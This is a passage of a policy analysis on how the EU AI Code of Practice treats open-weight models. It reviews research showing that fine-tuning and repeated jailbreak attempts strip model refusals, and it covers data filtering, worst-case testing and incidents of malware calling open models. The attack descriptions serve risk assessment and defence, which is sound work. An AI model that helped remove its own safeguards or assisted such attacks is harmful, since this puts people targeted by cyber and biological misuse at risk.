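A developer can partly withdraw an open-weight model. It can delete its own download page, ask other sites to remove copies and modified versions, and end any contracts with cloud companies that host the model. This could reduce use considerably if the model is very large, because few people own the hardware to run it and many users rent access from a host. It would have the least effect on people who want the model for the same reason the developer is withdrawing it. They have a strong reason to keep their copies, and the announcement may alert them to what the model can do.

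Changing the licence achieves less. The new terms bind people who download the model afterwards, but many developers use the Apache 2.0 licence, which they cannot revoke for people who already have a copy. It is also practically impossible for developers to recall copies that people have downloaded.

The Code makes no exception for openly released models. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* asked developers to describe in their Frameworks (the documents on how they manage severe risks) a process for taking a model out of service "where not openly released", and the third draft had a nearly identical qualifier. The qualifier applied only to describing the process, and the final text dropped that requirement altogether, so its removal does not show that the drafters deliberately took away an exemption from withdrawal. The third draft's duty to withdraw or recall a model also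 had no exception for open release, but it let a developer "otherwise address the systemic risks" instead, an alternative that the final version lacks.

Suppose a developer publishes a model and learns a year later that its risks are unacceptable. It could argue that it need not recall the model, because "as necessary" and "appropriate" cannot require the impossible, and a court might well agree. But this would be a poor defence of the original release, because the developer knew at the time that it could never get the model back. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has a category for published models that later move into its "Red Zone" of unacceptable risk. The only options left in that category are "ecosystem-level responses", which depend on other people.

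### How the decision moves to before release

The Code makes the method of release part of the risk assessment, so a developer cannot treat it as a separate business decision to make afterward. Appendix 1.3.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk for developers to consider, including "release and distribution strategies", a model's vulnerability to having its guardrails removed, and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse it. Weights that pose an acceptable risk on a server may pose an unacceptable one if anyone can download them. The appendix calls these sources "potential", so publication does not automatically count against a model. But when developers assess risk, "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, and somebody will almost certainly make such a version of an open-weight model.

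Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin between the risk a developer has measured and the level it considers unacceptable. The Code sets no number for this margin, but it must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off.

The margin has to be wider for open weights, as an invented example shows. A developer decides that a score of 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting would be unacceptable, and its new model scores 50%. Better tools and fine-tuning methods raise the score users can get from the same weights by eight points a year, so the model would reach 60% after 15 months. A developer that hosts the model could release it now, test it every six months, and add safeguards or retire it before it reaches 60%. A developer that publishes the weights has to allow for the whole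 period in which people will use the copies. If that period is three years, the developer needs a margin of 24 points and should publish only if the model scores 36% or less.

Real gains would not be so regular, and they might level off. The developer could also argue that its model will add less to the overall risk as more capable models become available. This argument is reasonable if those models are equally easy to misuse, but less so if they are all behind filters.

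Under Appendix 3, how a model must be tested depends on how people could use it. Evaluators must at least match the relevant attackers' ability to draw out its capabilities. If those attackers can download the weights and fine-tune them, testing with prompts alone is not enough. Evaluators must also test the model under the expected conditions of use, including with the tools that people already connect to similar models, unless the developer can rule out similar use of its own model. Developers that publish weights can rule out very little because they lack a host's ability to block some tools.

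The appendix also requires a developer to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more it relies on that safeguard to call the risk acceptable. The tests must include fine-tuning attacks, and the developer must consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective. A developer could therefore save effort by showing that its model is harmless without safeguards. Otherwise, it has to show that the safeguards will keep working against users it cannot monitor.

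The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations and normally requires independent external evaluators. A developer that looks early for qualified evaluators and finds none may go ahead without them, but must account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends the longest and deepest pre-release evaluations for the largest and most capable models, because some dangerous capabilities take time to discover. Twenty days may be enough for a hosted model, which its developer can keep testing and correcting, but it seems short for a model with published weights, because nobody can reverse the release.

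The developer gives its reasoning in the Model Report, including the safety margin, the limits of its safeguards and the conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. It must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market, but does not need the Office's approval. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can provide a shorter interim report by that date and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must justify the release, but need not include the detailed test results. The Office might therefore first see weak results three weeks after publication, when it could still have a hosted model corrected but could do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

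### The route for models no riskier than an existing one

A developer behind the frontier may be able to avoid some of this work. Appendix 2 has lighter requirements for a "similarly safe or safer model", which a developer compares with a "safe reference model". The comparison is separate for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. It has three conditions:

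1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may also disregard small improvements that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, for instance in architecture, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the new model riskier.

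If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer also doesn't have to update the report every six months. These exemptions save money and time, but Measures 4.2 and 5.1 still apply, as does incident reporting.

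The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer also needs "sufficient visibility" into it. The Code assumes a developer has this for its own models, and for other models if it has everything it would need to assess them fully, including the parameters. That practically excludes a rival's hosted model. A rival's open-weight model is a better candidate, but the weights alone reveal little about the training data, and the developer would have to allow a wider margin for what it does not know.

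The route should work well for a company that has already published one model and now wants to publish a smaller or slightly revised one. It could also suit a newcomer whose model only matches an open-weight model from before July 2025. It is much less suitable for a company that wants to use its own hosted model as the reference for an open-weight release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best hosted model on a test of practical biological knowledge. On that test alone, gpt-oss-120b would meet the second condition. It would probably fail the third, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, which is a known difference that could materially raise the risk.

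The weak point is the rule for older models, which lets a model from before July 2025 serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it properly, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer may overlook such grounds if it has little interest in finding them. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. For an open-weight model, the missing external evaluation would then happen long after people had downloaded it.

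### Releasing in stages

Developers can stage access to a model as a middle option between permanent hosting and immediate publication. Measure 5.1 includes this among its safeguards, with examples such as starting with vetted users, expanding access as monitoring results come in, or not offering the parameters for download at first. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also suggests controlled downloads for approved users, and argues that such arrangements preserve many of the benefits of openness, such as outside scrutiny.

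Hosting a model before publishing its weights gives the developer logs, reports of jailbreaks it can still fix, and time for unexpected capabilities to appear, all of which it loses after publication. It can also stop offering the model if something goes wrong. The developer must keep the weights secure until it publishes them.

Evidence from this period is limited because users of a hosted model mostly cannot fine-tune away its refusals. Six months without incidents therefore reveals little about how the model would behave after such fine-tuning, and the developer has to run those fine-tuning attacks itself. With controlled downloads, a single approved user can make the release public by leaking the files. Publishing the weights at the end of a staged release is as irreversible as publishing them immediately.

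Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness based on a model's risk and demonstrated safety. Developers would open a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, and less dangerous models could be fully open. This is close to what Measure 4.2 already requires of Signatories. Özcan and colleagues also point out the main difficulty with this approach, that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. A cautious developer would then lose users to a rival without making dangerous capabilities much harder to get. Common standards would help, but the Code leaves each Signatory to set and justify its own risk tiers.

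### How the wording on open weights changed

The second draft of the Code appeared on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The drafters changed several provisions that matter to open-weight developers.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
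| Strength of safeguards | State of the art, proportionate to the risk | State of the art, proportionate to the risk | Sufficiently robust, including against fine-tuning attacks, given the release strategy |
| Staged release | Framework describes whether and how | Best efforts to proceed in stages, as necessary | One example of a safeguard |
| Models similar to existing ones | Less evaluation if the risk profile is very similar | Reuse of earlier analysis, only for models derived directly from an assessed one | Exemptions for any similarly safe or safer model |
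| Monitoring after retirement | Open-source providers continue | No requirement | No requirement |

Some of these changes helped open-weight developers and others hurt them. Staged release became optional, and the rule on similar models became much broader. The chairs introduced a narrow version of that rule in the third draft, warning that too broad a definition could open a "big loop-hole" and asking for critical comments. But the final version covers models with no common origin and reference models that predate the Code. It also requires safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks, which neither draft had mentioned in its section on safeguards.

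The chairs said they dropped monitoring of retired models because it "seemed hard to implement especially for open-weights models" and was not the best use of resources. This supports a literal reading of the glossary on when monitoring ends.

The second draft also made explicit concessions to open-source providers by setting some of their numerical compliance targets at zero. For instance, the target share of research hours spent on exploratory safety work was 0% for companies that released only open-source models, compared with 10% for larger companies in general. But a developer that released a model only as open source, without building it into any system itself, had an extra duty to enforce its licence so that licensees would evaluate the model in their own systems. The third draft dropped the targets because developers could too easily meet them on paper, and it no longer made collecting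 information through licences mandatory. The final text therefore has fewer special provisions for open-weight developers, including both concessions and extra duties.

Hugging Face, which has an interest in the outcome because it hosts many open-weight models, objected mainly to the list of risks that every developer must assess. Its response to the first draft of the Code, *EU AI Act* (2024), argued that the list focused on remote risks and neglected more likely ones, such as failures of AI-written code in critical systems. Hugging Face feared that large companies could afford to produce assessments without scientific consensus behind them, while small and open developers depended on shared methods that did not yet exist.

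Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) repeated the objection to the third draft. Hugging Face accepted cyberattacks as a measurable risk, but called the other three risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) an "impossible challenge" for open developers. It asked the drafters to at least move these three to the list of optional risks. It also expected the rules to cover more companies than the drafters expected, because small teams were increasingly building very capable models. It did welcome the rule that spared developers from repeating work on derived models.

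The drafters broadened the rule Hugging Face liked and kept all four risks mandatory. In a smaller change, the final text lists automated AI research as a capability that may give rise to a risk, which matches Hugging Face's earlier complaint that such research is not itself a risk. Large-scale illegal discrimination, which Hugging Face had considered better grounded than most of the list, was among the mandatory risks in the second draft but is not in the final text. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in their Model Reports and can ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations, but these allowances depend on company size, not on whether a company publishes weights.

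Hugging Face's concern about measurement was reasonable. A developer that must prove a risk is acceptable needs a test that others trust, and in early 2025 there was little agreement on how to test for loss of control. The Code does allow qualitative estimates, and under its precautionary principle a lack of data does not justify ignoring a risk. But uncertainty requires a wider safety margin, which is harder for an open-weight developer than for one that hosts its model, because the open-weight developer must set the margin before it publishes and cannot correct it afterwards.

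## Experiments on safeguards in models whose weights are public

Researchers test whether a safeguard withstands fine-tuning by fine-tuning the model and checking how much of the safeguard remains. In several years of such tests, no published method of training a model to refuse harmful requests has reliably survived a determined attack by outsiders. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has worked much better, though mostly in small models and with fairly harmless subjects in place of dangerous ones. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI instead assumed that the safeguards would fail and measured how dangerous the models could then become.

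### Why trained refusals are fragile

A model acquires most of its knowledge in its main training run. Refusal training comes later, uses far less data and mainly teaches the model when to decline. The knowledge behind a refused answer stays in the weights, so someone can get the model to answer with little further training, because they don't have to teach it the subject.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which ten examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training, for less than $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack worked on both GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, and Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. Gomes argues that restricting the release of weights therefore leaves the underlying weakness in place. This is true, but a host that sells fine-tuning can screen the training data, test the fine-tuned model and refuse to run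 it, none of which the publisher of an open-weight model can do.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran a much broader test. It applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. It ran 40 trials for each combination of model and tampering to find the most harmful result. An automated grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

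The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models did no better. In a smaller follow-up using the same kind of attack on both models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83.

Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This condition matters because careless tampering can remove most of a model's knowledge along with its refusals. Without the condition, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%. However, the grader did not check whether harmful advice would work, so the scores show that the refusals had failed but not how much damage such small models could do.

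Two of the nine kinds of tampering used harmless training data, but they also weakened refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious kinds. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore weaken the safeguards by accident and pass the weaker version on to others.

Under the Code's robustness test, refusal training can support a claim that a model resists jailbreaking, but it provides almost no support for a claim that the model resists fine-tuning attacks. The experimental evidence would count against a Signatory that published a dangerous model and relied on its refusals.

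### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove. Some methods simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights so that the attacks fail. Others are meant to make the model "unlearn" a subject by disrupting how it processes text about that subject.

These defences tend to perform better in the papers that introduce them than in later tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, their developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best defences withstand only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Each step adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples, so 300 steps with 16 examples per batch would cover 4,800 examples. The two figures are therefore closer than they look, but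 several hundred steps is still very little work for someone who already has the hardware and data.

Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had published. One defence, CRL, left the model's general ability intact, but the average score after malicious tampering was 0.85 with or without it. Another, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to about 0.18 before any attack. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

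They then themselves applied seven defences to three models, using the settings recommended in the original papers. Four of the defences changed the average score after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. Two others lowered the Llama models' scores on the knowledge test to 0.07–0.09, about the level of random guessing, yet the tampered models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

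The defences worked better against a weak attack that used at most 64 steps and data with only 2% harmful examples. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against a full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 with every tuned version of the defences.

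Tamper-resistance training might therefore support a claim under the Code that a model keeps its safeguards when someone fine-tunes it in good faith on data that happens to contain a few harmful examples. It does not yet support a claim about deliberate attacks. *TamperBench* may be more useful to a Signatory than the defences it tested, because it is free software that the Signatory can use to run the Code's required fine-tuning tests on its own model.

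No defence of this kind is likely to be permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can only hope to make this difficult. If so, "sufficiently robust" has to mean that an attack takes more resources than the relevant attackers have, and a developer would have to say who those attackers are and what resources they have.

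### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

An attacker who wants dangerous knowledge from a model trained on filtered data has to teach it the subject, which should take much more data than recovering knowledge a model already has.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a filter removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A gentler version passed some of these documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

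O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions on subjects that are related to biological weapons but not very dangerous in themselves. Someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46% on the original question set. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

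The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, more than in any of the earlier studies they compared. The models trained on filtered data resisted over ten times more tampering than models defended by "circuit breaking", an unlearning method that had done well in previous comparisons. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

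Filtering did not measurably reduce performance in subjects outside biology, though O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss. They also tried adding false information about the dangerous subjects to the training data, hoping to make the models even harder to attack. This did not help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on those subjects.

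The main weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

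This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model. But finding and understanding the right paper is a large part of an expert's work. Human experts search their own field better than novices do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that models may also search better in fields they know, but states that no direct test of this in large models is known. A filtered model with a search engine might therefore still help an attacker less than an unfiltered one would, though the size of the difference is unknown.

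Running 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle in itself either. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost about $100 to rent at $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the real obstacle is good data, since the dataset and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and a truly dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. This may well be true for the first attacker, but if that attacker shares the fine-tuned model, others can use it for free.

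*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests a finer filter that removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. With the strictest version of the filter, the largest model did only as well in medicine as a model trained on unfiltered data would have done with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing computation only about 30-fold.

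The model with the finer filter scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology and none in more distant subjects. It was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, which is surprising because a model would seem to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise it. Rathi and Radford think the model learned to tell familiar from unfamiliar material, which is enough for a refusal.

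Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. This took 13 times as many tokens with the strictest filter as with a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many when whole documents had been filtered. The 1.5-fold result is much less impressive than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which also came from filtering documents. The two studies used different unlearning methods, measured recovery differently and filtered differently. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed documents against false alarms. Such choices may greatly affect how well filtering works in practice.

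OpenAI's work on gpt-oss supports the same conclusion. The company filtered hazardous biological material from the model's training data and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After both models' refusals were removed, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had made no substantial difference.

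A regulator could hardly judge a filter if the developer said only that it had used one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, noted in August 2025 that several large developers had mentioned filtering, but that their methods and the effectiveness of those methods were not publicly known. The institute took part in *Deep Ignorance* and has an interest in the method's success. The evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Stephen Casper helped lead *Deep Ignorance* and co-wrote *TamperBench* and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

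Filtering training data works better for some risks than others. It seems to work for precise scientific knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It has not reliably prevented toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, probably because a model can learn these from almost any part of the data. Cyberattacks are a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an open question.

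Of the safeguards that developers can build into a model, filtering the training data best supports a claim that the model withstands fine-tuning attacks. A developer could make this claim for biological and perhaps chemical weapons, up to the amount of tampering it had tested. The claim would not cover users who give the model documents or a search tool, so the developer would have to assess that risk separately.

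### Assuming the safeguards will fail

To show that a model is acceptable even without its safeguards, a developer has to build the most dangerous version it can and test that version. Most developers of open-weight models have instead reported how often the released version refuses harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues call this a key flaw because a determined attacker will modify the model.

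OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, training a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without loss of general ability. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology with access to a web browser and the other in cyberattacks.

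Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below the "High" level in its internal risk framework. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see whether its release would add to the capabilities already available.

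In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four more tests. The modified model did about as well as o3 on average, and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Most of the gain from tampering came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. An attacker with much less than a million dollars could probably have achieved a good part of that gain.

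In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain could have been due to chance, and it still scored below o3. Neither model completed any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and stopping too soon.

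According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company tested before release whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the High capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the company's own training methods had not achieved this. OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It decided that the release would not, because another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. These results were one factor in the decision to publish the weights.

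This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it has several limits. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small, that better tools might have improved the model's results, and that an attacker could try to restore the filtered documents. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, but that probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them, so it does not weaken the conclusion that the release added little.

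A more basic problem with the comparison with rivals is that if every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of small steps can lead to a very dangerous model without any single release looking reckless. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's first question is about absolute risk, which fits the Code well because a Signatory must decide whether its own model's risks are acceptable. The second question can add context but cannot replace that decision.

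Worst-case testing and filtering support different parts of a Signatory's case. Worst-case testing shows whether evaluators have matched attackers' ability to draw out dangerous capabilities, and it gives the developer a figure from which to measure its safety margin, but it does not show that any safeguard is robust. The method is rare so far. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found published results of pre-release worst-case tests for only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss.

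### Government tests in 2026

In 2026, government institutes in Britain and the United States published tests of several leading open-weight models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a Chinese model released that June as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which they asked it, without openly malicious wording, to develop working attacks on known software flaws. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

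CAISI tested the model only with prompts. It did not test any version without the built-in safeguards, and it describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The results are therefore evidence about jailbreaking and which requests the model refuses, but not about fine-tuning attacks.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly impeded the institute's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused, but a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusals. Both models performed about as well as leading hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

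The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It became available as a hosted service on 16 July 2026, and its weights were due to be published by 27 July. The institutes published preliminary results on 23 July and updated them in August (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

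The institutes had only 11 days between the hosted launch and the planned publication of the weights, while under the Code 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited their tests. The institutes published their first results four days before the weights were due, which left little time to act on them.

Results for fraud were more reassuring. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that British government testers tried 14 models on long tasks that imitated real crimes and found that text-based models gave little practical help. "Uncensored" open-weight models still posed a higher risk than hosted models with their safeguards in place.

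The government tests did not cover fine-tuning, so they do not change the evidence on it. They do weaken the argument OpenAI made in 2025 that its model was not capable enough to be very dangerous even without safeguards. The modified gpt-oss could not complete any simulated network attack without hints, while a year later a model intended for open release completed one unaided. The comparison is rough because the two simulations differed. But a developer of a model as capable as the newer one would now find it harder to argue that the worst case in cybersecurity is acceptable. There is also less evidence that filtering works in cybersecurity than in other areas.

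### What laboratory tests cannot show

A laboratory experiment can prove that a safeguard fails against a particular attack, but not that it would withstand others. O'Brien and colleagues accept that other kinds of tampering would probably have recovered more from their models. Attackers can also combine a model with others or compress it, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that researchers have hardly tested tamper-resistant models against these methods.

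Later tools can also make the same weights more capable. Even small differences in how testers use a model affect its scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse on mathematics tests without a prompt its developer had supplied. UK AISI did not try to maximise the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated their capabilities.

Tests can also exaggerate the danger. The simulated company network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Answering multiple-choice questions about viruses is much easier than growing one. Real attackers may lack the patience or data to repeat what researchers do in a laboratory, though some may have more money and time than researchers assumed in any of these studies.

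The largest gap in the evidence on filtering is that the models tested were small. By the usual rule of thumb for training computation, each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, roughly 1/440 of the AI Act's threshold for models with systemic risk. Rathi and Radford used even smaller models. They found that filtering suppressed knowledge more strongly as models grew, but larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover it. A Signatory that wants to rely on filtering would therefore have to test attacks on its own full-sized model, preferably with outside help, and leave a safety margin for attacks that nobody has tried.

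## What recorded incidents show about tracing misuse

In the few documented cases where attackers used models from developers that publish weights, someone other than the developer found the misuse, usually through files the attacker had left exposed. The developer could then have learned of it from the news. Developers that run their own models have far better records, but in July 2026 OpenAI took a week to recognise that its models had broken into another company.

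### Malware that called a Qwen model

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's government cyberattack response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails sent to government bodies. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the emails came from compromised accounts, impersonated ministry officials and carried a malicious program called LAMEHUG. The program sent written descriptions of what it needed to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state-sponsored hacking group.

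The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug* and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. It did not include a copy of the model, which would have taken up about 64 gigabytes. Hugging Face could therefore have logged the requests and blocked the accounts behind them, while Alibaba could only have asked Hugging Face to do so.

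CERT-UA examined a file attached to emails that recipients had found suspicious. It could identify the model because the malware had to specify which one to use. Security news sites covered the case that same month, so Alibaba could have learned of it from their coverage within three weeks. It is unclear whether Alibaba knew earlier.

Alibaba could have filled in much of a serious-incident report from this coverage. The intended victims, the chain of events and the model's identity were public, and the malware was evidence of the model's involvement. Alibaba could probably have quoted the model's inputs too, because the malware contained the prompts. Alibaba would have needed help from Hugging Face or the owners of infected computers to get the model's answers.

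No such report was due, since the Act's duties for these models began only in August 2025. The model is also very probably below the systemic-risk threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 32 billion parameters would need about 52 trillion tokens of training data to reach it.

### A university prototype mistaken for ransomware

On 25 August 2025, the security company ESET found a ransomware program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, according to ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025). Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. This program used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two open-weight models that OpenAI had released earlier that month. ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware* reports that the model ran locally, so neither OpenAI nor any hosting company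 would have had logs of its use.

The program ESET called PromptLock was a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it during testing without marking it as academic work. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the prototype did not work outside the laboratory and that ESET mistook the files for working criminal ransomware. However, ThaiCERT's notice from the same week says ESET believed it was a proof of concept.

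Nobody was harmed, so there was no serious incident to report. But OpenAI could have learned of the program within weeks of releasing the model, and the file contained the model's name and the prompts. ESET correctly identified the model before it was publicly known who had written the program or why. The program turned out to be a university experiment, so a developer that immediately reported every such discovery would sometimes be reporting research.

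LAMEHUG and PromptLock were easy to link to a model because they called one while running. Malware that an attacker merely wrote with a model's help seldom contains such a clue, and it is simpler to use because it doesn't need access to a model.

### The South Korean bank attacks

News of a larger case, involving break-ins at South Korean banks, emerged on 30 September 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the attacks exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. Investigators had traced the attacks to 33 internet addresses.

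A week later, the American security company CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The company had traced the attacks it studied to a single internet address (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). The server at that address ran ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool that uses AI to test a network's defences, and had a folder that anyone could open. The folder led CrowdStrike to a second server in Hong Kong, where other open folders contained the tool's settings and records of the attacker's AI sessions.

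The settings showed that ARTEX mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike thought with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) notes that the attacker's identity, the full extent of the break-ins and the amount of stolen data remained unconfirmed.

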